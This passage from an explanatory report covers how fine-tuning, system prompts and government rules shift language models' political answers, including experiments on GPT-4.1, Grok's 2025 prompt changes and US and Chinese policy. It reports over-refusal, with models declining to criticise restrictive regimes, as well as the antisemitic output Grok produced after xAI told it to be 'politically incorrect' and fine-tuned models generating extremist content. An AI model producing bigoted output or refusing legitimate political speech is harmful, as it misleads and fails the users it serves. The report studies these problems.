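| Average of ten such categories | 0.58 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Food and drink | 0.52 | −0.11 | +0.14 | −0.01 |
| Control questions | 0.51 | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics moved the model's score on criminal justice questions from 0.65 to 0.33. This shift of 0.32 was larger than the shift of about 0.26 on economics questions left out of the training data. Scores on control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, hardly moved, so the fine-tuning did not push every score in one direction.

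Some of the spread may be little more than word association. The team asked the models 160 questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork in the road. People's answers to these questions presumably don't depend on their economic views. The original GPT-4.1 chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after training on right-leaning economics and fell to 42% after training on left-leaning economics.

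The fine-tuned models also produced some extreme answers. The team wrote 85 leading prompts about hard-right views and 85 about hard-left views, and scored the answers from 0 (no extreme content) to 1. The original model scored 0.09 on the hard-right prompts and 0.11 on the hard-left ones. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics raised these scores to 0.28 and 0.31, and fine-tuning on left-leaning economics raised them to 0.17 and 0.37. Some of the right-trained models' answers attributed racial inequality to inherited differences, and some of the left-trained model's answers defended political violence. Because the prompts invited such content, the scores do not indicate how often ordinary users would see it. Right-leaning data raised the hard-left score by 0.20, compared with 0.26 for left-leaning data. A general loss of caution would explain why right-leaning data had this effect, whereas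 a right-wing persona would not.

### What the balanced answers did

The balanced economics answers moved the model to the right in all ten political categories, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-leaning implications compared with GPT-4.1's starting point. A developer who added these 200 answers to make the model fairer on economics would also have changed its answers on policing and the environment, and probably would not have checked for changes there.

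The model may instead have learned to balance its answers in general, which would also fit the figures. It started left of the midpoint, so any move towards the middle was a move to the right. The shift was largest in the categories where the model had started furthest left. Scores for the ten categories started between 0.54 and 0.65 and ended between 0.51 and 0.54, still slightly left of centre. If this explanation is right, a developer aiming for the midpoint might welcome the side effect. But the explanation doesn't fit the result for Google's open model Gemma-3, which the team tested by making it choose between left-leaning and right-leaning options. Gemma-3 initially chose the left-leaning option only 39% of the time, and the balanced data lowered this to 32%, further from the middle.

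Training a model to give balanced answers can also cause harm. After training on the balanced answers, GPT-4.1 scored 0.28 for extreme content on the hard-right prompts, as high as after training on the right-leaning answers. In a repeat with more answers per prompt, however, it scored clearly lower than the right-trained model. The grader's instructions count "both sides" treatment of a bigoted premise as partly extreme, so part of the rise may be false balance, where the model applies a format that suits tax policy to claims it should plainly reject.

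### Music, office policy and business advice

The team next tried subjects further from politics. They wrote 100 casual questions about music and two sets of answers, one favouring country and the other favouring pop, indie and hip-hop. Training on the country answers moved GPT-4.1 about 0.22 to the right across the ten political categories, slightly further than training on right-leaning economics had. The other set moved it 0.15 to the left. On a German voting-advice questionnaire, the original model's answers were closest to those of the Greens, while the country-music model's were closest to those of the far-right AfD.

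However, the music answers can convey moral attitudes as well as taste, and a model could pick these up. One answer in the country set, for example, recommends music for children partly because the lyrics aren't filthy. Another pair of sets, contrasting a snobbish love of classical music with an open enthusiasm for popular music, had less consistent effects. The classical set moved answers about personal relationships to the right and answers about the environment to the left. The persona hypothesis would predict roughly this, since a snobbish music professor has no obvious political party.

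The tests that were more realistic for developers used business and workplace data. The team wrote 62 practical finance questions, such as whether a company should pay for an acquisition with bonds or bank debt, and had Claude answer them from market-oriented, progressive and balanced perspectives. They also wrote 50 workplace answers in the style of a human resources consultant. One warns that ordering everyone back to the office would burden carers and disabled employees, and another treats a high departure rate among women as a failure of the system.

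| Training data | Average political shift compared with the academic economics set on the same side |
|---|---|
| Market-oriented business answers | 73% as far right |
| Progressive business answers | 78% as far left |
| Workplace answers | 90% as far left |

These sets looked like ordinary company data, but the team had written each one from a chosen point of view. The balanced business answers moved the model by only 0.01, so business data does not necessarily change a model's politics. The danger is that a company may not notice the slant in its own material. A human resources department that wrote the workplace answers might see them simply as good practice.

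Tone can matter as well as content. Rewriting the academic economics answers in a chatbot's friendly style, with the same arguments, reduced the average shift from 0.20 to 0.13 for the right-leaning set and from 0.20 to 0.16 for the left-leaning one. But on the Political Compass, the friendly right-leaning answers moved the model further right than the academic ones did. In an experiment on food safety, training on accurate advice in the voice of a wellness magazine lowered the model's score for challenging users' dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.58 out of 1.

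### Comparison with examples in a prompt

A developer can also show a model examples in its prompt without training it. Graham and colleagues gave the original GPT-4.1 five question-and-answer pairs from each training set, along with an instruction to continue in the same style and values on all topics. They call the extra shift from fine-tuning "amplification":

amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift with five examples in the prompt

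On new economics questions, putting the examples in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning on them did. The right-leaning examples moved the model by −0.21 in the prompt and −0.26 after fine-tuning, and the left-leaning ones moved it by +0.17 and +0.24. On the ten other political categories, the left-leaning examples moved it by about 0.15 in the prompt and about 0.20 after fine-tuning. The right-leaning examples also moved it by about 0.20 after fine-tuning, but by only 0.01 in the prompt.

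The team recommends putting training examples in a prompt to preview quickly which way fine-tuning will move a model. This worked well for the left-leaning data, but would have given false reassurance about the right-leaning data. On criminal justice, right-leaning examples in the prompt moved the model slightly left, whereas fine-tuning moved it far to the right. A shift under prompting is a useful warning, but seeing no shift is weak evidence that the training data is safe.

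### How well the results hold up

Using GPT-4.1 to grade versions of itself could have distorted the scores, so the team had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the same test answers from the economics-trained models. The shifts they found in each category correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with those found by GPT-4.1, but the size of the shifts depended more on the grader. Across the four graders, the average shift ranged from 0.14 to 0.21 for right-leaning economics and from 0.15 to 0.24 for left-leaning economics.

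The team also gave the models 159 forced choices between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, a format that needs no grader. The original model chose the left-leaning option 70% of the time, the right-trained model 42% and the left-trained model 86%. These figures average over both orders of the options, which mattered because the right-trained model's preferred answer changed with the order on 40% of the questions.

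The effect does not require text written by a model. Training on 147 questions and answers published by right-leaning think tanks moved GPT-4.1 by −0.07, and training on 92 from left-leaning ones moved it by +0.11. This material was more openly political than the economics sets, so it is a weaker test of whether narrow training affects a model's wider politics. Almost all the fine-tuned models stayed within a percentage point of their original scores in school mathematics, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would not notice the political shift.

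The effect was much smaller on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3. Right-leaning economics moved it 0.04 to the right and left-leaning economics moved it 0.09 to the left. The balanced set moved it 0.06 to the right, further than the right-leaning set did. The team trained only one model on each dataset, so the margins of error don't cover differences between training runs, and the ranking of these small shifts may not be reliable.

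Mixing in general data reduced the rightward shift more than the leftward one. When the team combined each economics set with an equal number of programming, productivity and how-to answers, the average rightward shift fell from 0.20 to 0.02, but the leftward shift fell only from 0.20 to 0.10 and remained clear in all ten categories. They suggest that dilution weakens right-leaning training more because that training works against GPT-4.1's existing left lean. General data may not be politically neutral. In the 2024 experiment by Chen and colleagues, 52,000 general examples moved Llama-2 to the left on their own.

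All of this concerns supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and only in models that don't reason before answering. Graham and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which developers use for much of post-training. It may be no safer, since Wang and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in a reasoning model, o3-mini, just by rewarding it for bad advice.

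### The sports-team experiment

Political answers can also change without moving left or right. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to name teams from coastal states as its favourites and another to name teams from the South. The training sets had 98 and 99 examples, each with the same question and a team's name. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

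The original model and two fine-tuned models rated their support for nine political causes, parties and institutions from 0 to 9. The two fine-tuned models gave mostly similar ratings. Both supported the right to bear arms, a conservative position, more than the original model did, but they also supported abortion. Both often rated the US immigration enforcement agency 0, while the original model rated it 5. When Terry asked for reasons, the fine-tuned models sometimes contradicted their own ratings or wrote nonsense.

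Terry suggests that the training may have simply taught the models to voice opinions, or made them less coherent. Either could explain why opposite datasets had similar effects. The experiment is weak evidence against the persona hypothesis. It used only one model, two training runs and nine questions, and a list of team names reveals much less about a person than answers that give reasons for liking country music. Still, a developer who looked only for a shift to the left or right could have missed these changes, because some went in opposite political directions.

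### Fixing one topic without moving the rest

Suppose a model scores 0.62 on taxes and 0.50 on policing, on the scale Graham and colleagues used. A developer adds right-leaning answers about taxes until the tax score falls to 0.50. If the policing score moves by the same amount, it falls to 0.38, and the model has a new lean that a test on taxes would not reveal. The developer needs to measure other political topics before and after the change, as well as some non-political questions. Testing only neighbouring topics would not be enough, because the right-leaning economics data moved answers about criminal justice even more than answers about economics.

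Right-leaning examples are a risky way to cancel a left lean, because the model may learn the right-leaning stance as well as the correction. Balanced examples caused much smaller shifts in GPT-4.1, but the developer would still need to check whether the model had started to treat questions with a clear answer as open. Mixing in general data can reduce the side effects, but it may also weaken the correction, and the developer would need to measure that data's own lean. Training more than one copy of the model would help separate real side effects from chance.

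Developers may also be able to control what a model infers from its examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Llama model on documents that gave different reasons for the same cheese preferences. The first copy's documents explained them by a preference for affordable things, and the second's by a preference for American things. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies identically on the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. A developer could similarly train a model on the reasons for a correction before adding the examples. One such reason might be that answers about taxes should give both parties' arguments fairly.

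This method may not survive later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a related experiment that trained models on documents about well-behaved and badly behaved AI systems. The effects tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. A developer who relied on such documents would have to repeat the tests on the finished model.

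## Tuning a model toward one political side

A modest set of training examples with a political stance on a narrow range of subjects can shift a model's answers on many others. This helps a developer who wants a partisan model but is a problem for one who wants a neutral model.

David Rozado, an associate professor in New Zealand, showed in early 2023 how little it costs to tune a model toward one political side. He gave ChatGPT 15 political orientation tests, and 14 classified its answers as left-leaning. He then fine-tuned a model from OpenAI's GPT family to give right-leaning answers and called it RightWingGPT. The Manhattan Institute (2023), which published the work, put the computing cost at $300. Rozado used just over 5,000 training examples, according to a post of his that appears in the forum thread *The Crazy Years*. OpenAI had already paid for the expensive initial training, which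 included plenty of conservative writing, so the fine-tuning only had to make right-leaning answers the default.

Rozado never released RightWingGPT, but he let the New York Times try it. According to a passage from the newspaper reposted on Slashdot, the model's answers praised free markets, played down the consequences of climate change and sometimes repeated misinformation popular on the right. The tuning had changed factual answers as well as opinions, and a political quiz would not reveal the factual changes.

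Fine-tuning can shift a model in any political direction. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes a team that used posts from Truth Social to make models lean right and posts from political forums on Reddit to make them lean left. A later Manhattan Institute report adds that cheap fine-tuning can also produce a moderate model.

RightWingGPT only had to score somewhere on the right in a political quiz. A company with millions of users has to change the answers it dislikes without altering the others or introducing factual errors. xAI has been trying to do this with Grok since 2023.

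### Grok's tuning, 2023 to 2025

Elon Musk announced plans for a rival to ChatGPT in April 2023. He complained that OpenAI was training its model to be politically correct, and promised a "truth-seeking" one instead. His company xAI released Grok that November, and users soon noticed that it gave progressive answers. The Decoder reported that Grok leaned left in Rozado's tests too. Musk blamed the internet text that Grok was trained on, and said xAI would move it closer to "politically neutral".

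Musk's stated aims were truth and neutrality, but he also objected to individual answers that conflicted with his views. In June 2025 Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He called this "objectively false" and said he was working on it. Most counts of deaths in political attacks over that period supported Grok's answer.

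Much of the visible tuning happened in the system prompt, which xAI began to publish in May 2025.

| Date (2025) | Instruction in the system prompt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| February | Ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. | Users found the line. xAI blamed an employee and removed it. |
| May | Give a particular response on a political topic. | Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI called the edit unauthorised and started publishing its prompts. |
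| Early July | Assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated. | Grok posted antisemitic messages two days later, and xAI deleted the second part. |
| Mid-July | Base answers on independent analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. | xAI added this after users saw the new Grok 4 searching for Musk's opinions before it answered contested questions. |

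On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on the social network X praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and linked people with Jewish surnames to hatred of white people. xAI took down posts and apologised a few days later. It blamed an update to the code that fed instructions to the account, not the language model itself. The update, which was live for 16 hours, added instructions to reply like a human, match the tone of the post being answered and not fear offending people who are politically correct. According to xAI, these instructions led Grok to put being engaging ahead of its other values and echo extremist posts in the same threads.

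This explanation is plausible, since many of the messages were replies to provocative posts and models readily adapt to cues about their audience. But xAI is its only source, and it does not rule out the instruction xAI had published two days earlier, which also encouraged political incorrectness, as a cause. People who call themselves politically incorrect write about many things, and some of what they write is bigoted. The persona hypothesis suggests that a model infers a character from its training data. If it also infers one from its instructions, "politically incorrect" describes a much wider range of characters than xAI wanted.

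In September 2025 the New York Times published an analysis of how the prompt changes affected Grok's ordinary answers. Reporters asked the model 41 political questions under successive versions of the prompt. By July 11 the answers had moved right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. They had moved left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination. xAI could change a single answer quickly. When Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation, Musk apologised for the "idiotic" reply, and by the next day Grok was naming one of his favourite concerns, low fertility. The company had much less control over which answers moved, and in which direction, when it used a general instruction about tone or media bias.

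### How Grok compares in 2026

The most detailed recent measurement comes from Sweden, which held a parliamentary election in September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the sort of text people request from chatbots, such as essays, speeches and social media posts. They combined 107 Swedish policy proposals with 77 writing tasks and wrote three versions of each combination, one neutral ("write an essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro"), one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. They sent each model the resulting 24,717 prompts in July and August, for a total of 148,302.

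Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified each text on a five-point scale from wholly in favour of the proposal (+2) to wholly against it (−2). A model's position on an issue is the average over its texts, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 wrote 11 texts wholly in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 wholly against:

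position = (2 × 11 + 1 × 1 + 0 × 25 − 1 × 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok stood apart on a group of issues to do with gender, migration and crime.

| Proposal (neutral version) | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Make health and school staff report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
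| Allow deportation of dual citizens | +1.55 | +0.68 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

Part of this gap may come from Grok's style rather than its politics. Even the neutral prompts invited an argument in favour, and no model opposed any proposal in most of its texts. Grok argued in favour most often. Most of its texts were wholly supportive on 50 of the 107 issues, compared with 2 for ChatGPT's model, which usually wrote balanced texts. All but one of the proposals in the table are conservative, so a model that simply agreed more would look more conservative on them. A tendency to agree doesn't explain Grok's opposition to a third legal gender or its distance from the political parties.

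Bruinsma and colleagues measured that distance on 97 issues, using the positions that Swedish voting-advice websites assign to the eight parties in parliament. A distance of zero would mean complete agreement on every issue.

| Party | Grok 4.3 | Range of the other five models |
|---|---|---|
| Left Party | 1.92 | 1.71–1.78 |
| Greens | 1.73 | 1.50–1.61 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.49 | 1.45–1.52 |
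| Moderates (centre-right) | 1.49 | 1.56–1.60 |
| Sweden Democrats (nationalist right) | 1.57 | 1.68–1.75 |

Grok was further than any other model from the two most left-wing parties, and closer than any other to the Moderates and the Sweden Democrats. But it was as close to the Social Democrats as to the Moderates, and none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model. The measure also tends to place models closer to parties with mild positions. The websites code each party as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never 0, so a model that wrote only balanced texts would come out closest to whichever party held the fewest strong views. The comparison between models is therefore more informative than the ranking of parties. The team has prepared a sample of 540 texts for people to code as a check on the AI classifier's labels, but has not finished that work.

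In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects the result with Musk's statement that he wants Grok to be closer to his own politics. The study cannot prove this connection because it did not test an earlier Grok. The change Timoneda found between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3 on abortion makes the connection more likely, as do Grok's approval scores in the American study. Those scores favoured conservatives on deportation and transgender athletes, issues close to those that stood out in the Swedish study.

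If xAI wanted to bring Grok closer to Musk's views, it has partly succeeded. Grok is now clearly to the right of its competitors on migration and gender. It is not conservative overall, though, and in the Washington Post's test it still gave only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones. If the aim was neutrality, as Musk said in 2023, the tuning has been less successful. It has replaced a fairly consistent left lean with leans in both directions, most of which an average would hide.

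### The US order on "woke AI"

Governments can also push models toward one side, or insist that they stop leaning toward the other. On July 23, 2025, Trump signed an order limiting which language models federal agencies may buy. At the signing he said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

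The official text, in the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), is more measured. It opens with complaints about "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), which it calls one of the most pervasive and destructive ideologies in AI. Its examples include Gemini's images of 2024 and a model that told a user not to misgender anyone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. Agencies may then buy only models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles":

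- Truth-seeking: a model must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- Ideological neutrality: a model must be a neutral, nonpartisan tool that does not slant answers towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

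The exception at the end lets a federal speechwriter ask for a one-sided speech. It also lets a company meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt or other documents that reveal its model's ideological judgments. The order applies only to government purchasing and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in December 2025, explains how to apply the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies and give staff a way to report answers that break the principles. Sellers must supply at least an acceptable use policy, a document describing the model, user guides and a channel for complaints. Agencies can ask for more, including system prompts, the results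 of bias tests that use matched political prompts, and any changes the developer made to satisfy a foreign government. The guidance expires after two years unless the office extends it.

Most of this evidence comes from the sellers. In a Lawfare article, Hickok (2026) criticised the guidance for letting them evaluate themselves and for subjecting existing contracts to weak scrutiny. The guidance also sets no passing score. Because results depend so much on the test, a company could choose a test its model does well on and still report honest figures.

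The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, then spent most of 2026 turning the principles into contract terms.

| Text | Truth-seeking | Ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, July 2025 | Required | Required, with an exception for judgments that the user prompts or can see. DEI is the example of a dogma. |
| Budget office guidance, December 2025 | Same wording | Same exception, but no mention of DEI in the principle |
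| GSA draft, March 2026 | Same duty, subject to "commercial efforts" | DEI is the example again, and the exception is gone. |
| GSA clause, October 2026 | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and open about uncertainty | The ban on partisan judgments is mostly gone, but the government may test for "unsolicited ideological content". |

The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government test models against its own benchmarks without revealing them. It would also have made a contractor that broke the principles pay to remove the model. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that companies objected to the "unbiased AI principles" as vague, and that one industry coalition said contractors who only resell or operate someone else's model cannot guarantee its neutrality.

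The GSA gave way on much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause caps a contractor's liability for removal costs at 25% of the order. But the clause lets the government suspend a model at any time, and it requires contractors to report within seven days any significant change that makes the model more biased. It took effect on October 19, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some people who had commented on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. The order and the budget office's guidance still call for both principles, so agencies have to reconcile them with a standard clause that spells out only one.

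### Where the two principles conflict

For many requests, such as one for a picture of an 18th-century pope, an accurate response is also neutral. Accuracy and neutrality conflict when evidence supports a claim that one side regards as ideology.

The order's description of DEI includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Suppose an official at the Labor Department asks a model whether American employers discriminate by race. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) reports an experiment in which about 83,000 invented job applications were sent to large companies. Applicants with distinctively Black names were about 2 percentage points less likely to hear back. Truth-seeking requires the model to report this, although a reader might treat the paper's title as a sign of ideology. It also requires the model to report that scores on the best-known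 test of unconscious bias predict people's behaviour only weakly, which many supporters of DEI would rather leave out. A test for "unsolicited ideological content" that searched for phrases such as "systemic racism" would fail this accurate answer.

The word "intentionally" creates a different problem because it brings the rule close to judging neutrality by the developer's aim. An accidental left lean would not break the rule, though it might break the broader requirement to be a neutral tool. A developer who noticed the lean and trained against it would be making deliberate political judgments about where the middle lies, so on a strict reading the order is more lenient toward a developer who does nothing.

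The March draft would have added another conflict. It would have dropped the exception for prompted judgments and also forbidden models to refuse requests because of a company's own policies. A model asked for a speech attacking a carbon tax could not have declined, yet its maker might have had to argue that the speech was not a partisan judgment. The order's original wording handles this case better.

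Truth-seeking should take priority on factual questions and neutrality on questions of value. The order can be read that way, since it applies its truth-seeking principle to requests for "factual information or analysis". But none of these texts explains who decides which kind of question a user has asked. In a contract, the government decides whether to suspend the model.

### The arguments over government pressure

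Supporters can make a reasonable case for the order. The government, as a customer, may insist on a product that doesn't alter historical facts. Most models lean left by default, and the order came after a well-documented failure. Public servants of both parties will use these tools to draft letters and summarise evidence, and citizens cannot choose which model an agency uses. Letting companies comply through disclosure is also less demanding for them than requiring balanced answers.

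The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, wants to apply similar reasoning to everyone. In July 2026 it proposed a policy under which a company could be deceiving consumers if it distorted its model's answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The FTC (2026) argues that people expect objectivity from such tools, so a hidden slant breaks an implied promise. Arnold & Porter (2026), a law firm, quotes the agency's example of a developer who secretly trains a model to correct "historical injustices" in the facts. A company could avoid liability by disclosing its aims prominently and persistently enough to change what customers expect.

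Free-speech groups with different politics oppose the proposal. In a joint comment, the civil liberties group EFF (2026) and two allies argue that it would violate the First Amendment by making the FTC an arbiter of AI output. TechFreedom adds that forcing companies to label themselves as partisan is compelled speech. The libertarian Cato Institute agrees with the FTC that some state AI laws threaten free expression, but wants the agency to show restraint too. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of other people's posts as protected expression. That precedent may not fully apply to a chatbot's answers, because nobody at the company selects them one by one.

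These objections are stronger against the FTC's proposal than against the order, because a government has wide freedom to choose what it buys but much less to decide what private companies tell private customers. The order could still affect those customers, since a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to train one model for everyone than to keep a separate one for the government.

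The most serious criticism is that "neutral" will come to mean whatever suits the party in power. The EFF describes the order as an attempt to strong-arm companies into conforming with the administration's agenda. The order's text gives this criticism some support, because it names only one side's ideas as dogma. A future administration could keep the same two principles and replace DEI with "climate denial" or "Christian nationalism". Companies also face pressure outside the contracts. *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political 'even-handedness' rating* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, publicly accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology, and that the company publicised its even-handedness scores during the dispute.

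One test of the order's fairness is whether agencies apply it to a model that leans the other way. In August 2025 a coalition led by the advocacy group Public Citizen asked the budget office to bar Grok from federal use, citing its antisemitic output. The following month, the GSA instead agreed to supply Grok to agencies for 42 cents each. The guidance did not exist yet and xAI had withdrawn the instructions it blamed for the output, so the agreement does not prove a double standard. But xAI's owner publicly adjusts Grok's answers to match his opinions, which is a clear case of intentional encoding, and the government should have to explain why such a model qualifies.

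### China's rule and its effects

China's requirement is much broader. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. These services must uphold the "core socialist values", an official list of 12 that includes patriotism, harmony, democracy and the rule of law. They also must not produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system, or that damages the country's image.

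A technical standard turns this into a test. Developers must keep a bank of questions that a model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. They must also keep a bank of questions on similar subjects that it should answer, including questions about China's political system and history, and it may refuse at most 5% of those. The authorities evidently want models to discuss politics in the approved way rather than avoid it.

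The results are clearest on Chinese politics. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions on the subject to Chinese and American models. Models from DeepSeek and Baidu refused to answer about a third of them, while models from OpenAI and Meta refused fewer than 3%. The Chinese models' answers also tended to be shorter and less accurate. US government evaluators found in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as American models. The evaluators had an interest in that conclusion, but it is consistent with the academic work.

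Outside those topics, the rule may have little effect. In the Swedish study, DeepSeek V4 Pro's positions closely resembled those of Claude, Gemini and Mistral. It refused more often than any other model, but only 2.9% of the time. A Swede who used it to write about taxes and schools would see no sign of Chinese censorship, and might then trust its answers about Taiwan.

In both China and the US, officials decide which ideas count as ideology, but the American rules are narrower. China requires every AI service offered to the public to uphold a named doctrine. The US order applies only to government purchases, and although it names a doctrine to avoid, it lets a company keep its slant if it discloses it. American critics can also sue, and the GSA rewrote its clause because companies objected.

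A government may not need a rule to influence models made elsewhere. In July 2026 the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its content decisions, published a study of how AI models respond to requests for political criticism. According to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*, the Board asked ten models from six companies for material such as protest flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. It used Freedom House's rankings to classify countries as permissive or restrictive. The models refused 14% of requests about permissive countries and 34% of those about restrictive ones.

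AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude wrote pamphlets criticising Trump and King Charles but declined to write them about the leaders of China and Saudi Arabia or the king of Thailand. According to the summary of the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI are significantly less likely to criticise restrictive regimes. xAI is the only one of the six companies that the summary does not list.

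The Board does not claim that companies intended this. Developers may have trained models to be careful about local laws, such as Thailand's ban on insulting the monarchy, and the models may then apply those laws to a user in Ohio. Whatever the cause, a test that compares only Democrats with Republicans would miss the problem. Calvert (2026), in *Chilling Political Dissent*, contrasts this documented problem with the FTC's speculation about companies that secretly distort facts. He has a point about the evidence, but models' left lean is also well documented, and the FTC is concerned with hidden intent, which is hard to document from outside.

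### Should there be openly partisan models?

Neutrality is hard to define, and governments may abuse the word. One alternative, which Fisher and colleagues also list, is to let companies build models with open political leanings and let people choose among them. Newspapers have worked like this for centuries, and a reader who buys a conservative paper knows what to expect. A company that admits its slant is also more honest than one that has a slant but claims to be balanced. Competition would prevent any single company or government from setting the politics of everyone's answers. RightWingGPT cost $300, which suggests that small groups could afford to build their own models.

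Chatbots differ from newspapers in ways that weaken the comparison. Anyone can buy a rival's paper and criticise what it printed, but a chatbot's answers are private and differ from user to user, so nobody else sees most of its errors. People also often use whichever model comes with their phone, search engine or employer's software. Labels can mislead too, since users of Gab's Arya may think they have chosen a conservative source, although it gave many left-only answers in the Washington Post's test.

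The main worry, which Stray and colleagues also raise, is that people will no longer have any source in common. If conservatives ask one model about a disputed election and liberals ask another, the two groups can end up arguing from different facts. RightWingGPT produced misinformation, which suggests that this could happen even when a developer intends to change only a model's opinions.

It is not clear how many people want a partisan model. Reader ratings from Westwood and colleagues and from the approval study suggest that most people are content with balanced answers. If that holds outside experiments, partisan models will probably appeal only to a minority and do limited harm to shared sources of information. But both studies asked people to rate individual answers. Someone who picks a chatbot because they admire its owner or distrust its rivals may never compare it with a balanced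 one.

Partisan models are therefore easiest to defend when neutral ones are also widely available, and hardest when a partisan model is the only one in an office, a school or a government service. Their slant should also be limited to questions of value. A progressive model and a conservative one can give different answers on whether to raise the minimum wage while giving the same figure for how many workers earn it. Outsiders can test this by asking both models the same factual questions.

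## What neutrality requires of a deployed product

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use a general-purpose product whose maker promises balance. To keep that promise, the company has to write rules for its model that don't contradict one another. It also has to check that the model follows those rules in every language the product supports, and with web search, memory and other businesses' instructions added.

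### What the companies ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's set of rules for its models. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the version of October 29, 2026 is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new text similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Under an earlier version, whose rules appear in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, models were to assume an objective point of view and not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views.

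Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, a long document that the company uses in training and introduced in January 2026 with the announcement *Claude's new constitution*. Askell and Carlsmith, its main writers, want Claude to be fair and to be seen as fair by people across the political spectrum. Its rules on politics largely repeat the list that Anthropic published with its even-handedness test in 2025.

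| Matter | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolicited opinions | Claude should generally avoid them, as most professionals who deal with the public do. | ChatGPT should be objective by default and help users explore several perspectives. |
| Loaded terms | Claude should use neutral terms where possible. | OpenAI's bias test marks an answer down for amplifying a user's slanted language. |
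| Arguing a side on request | Claude should make the best case for most viewpoints, in a way that their supporters would recognise. | Models should present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. |
| Accuracy | Claude should be accurate and comprehensive on sensitive topics too. | Users can adjust the tone of an answer, but this should not change the facts. |
| The user's own views | Claude should engage respectfully with a wide range of views. | ChatGPT should not simply echo the user or validate everything they say. |

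Much of the right-hand column comes from OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025). The two companies want nearly the same behaviour, and few users would object to any single rule. The rules are difficult to follow because a model often has to apply several of them in one answer.

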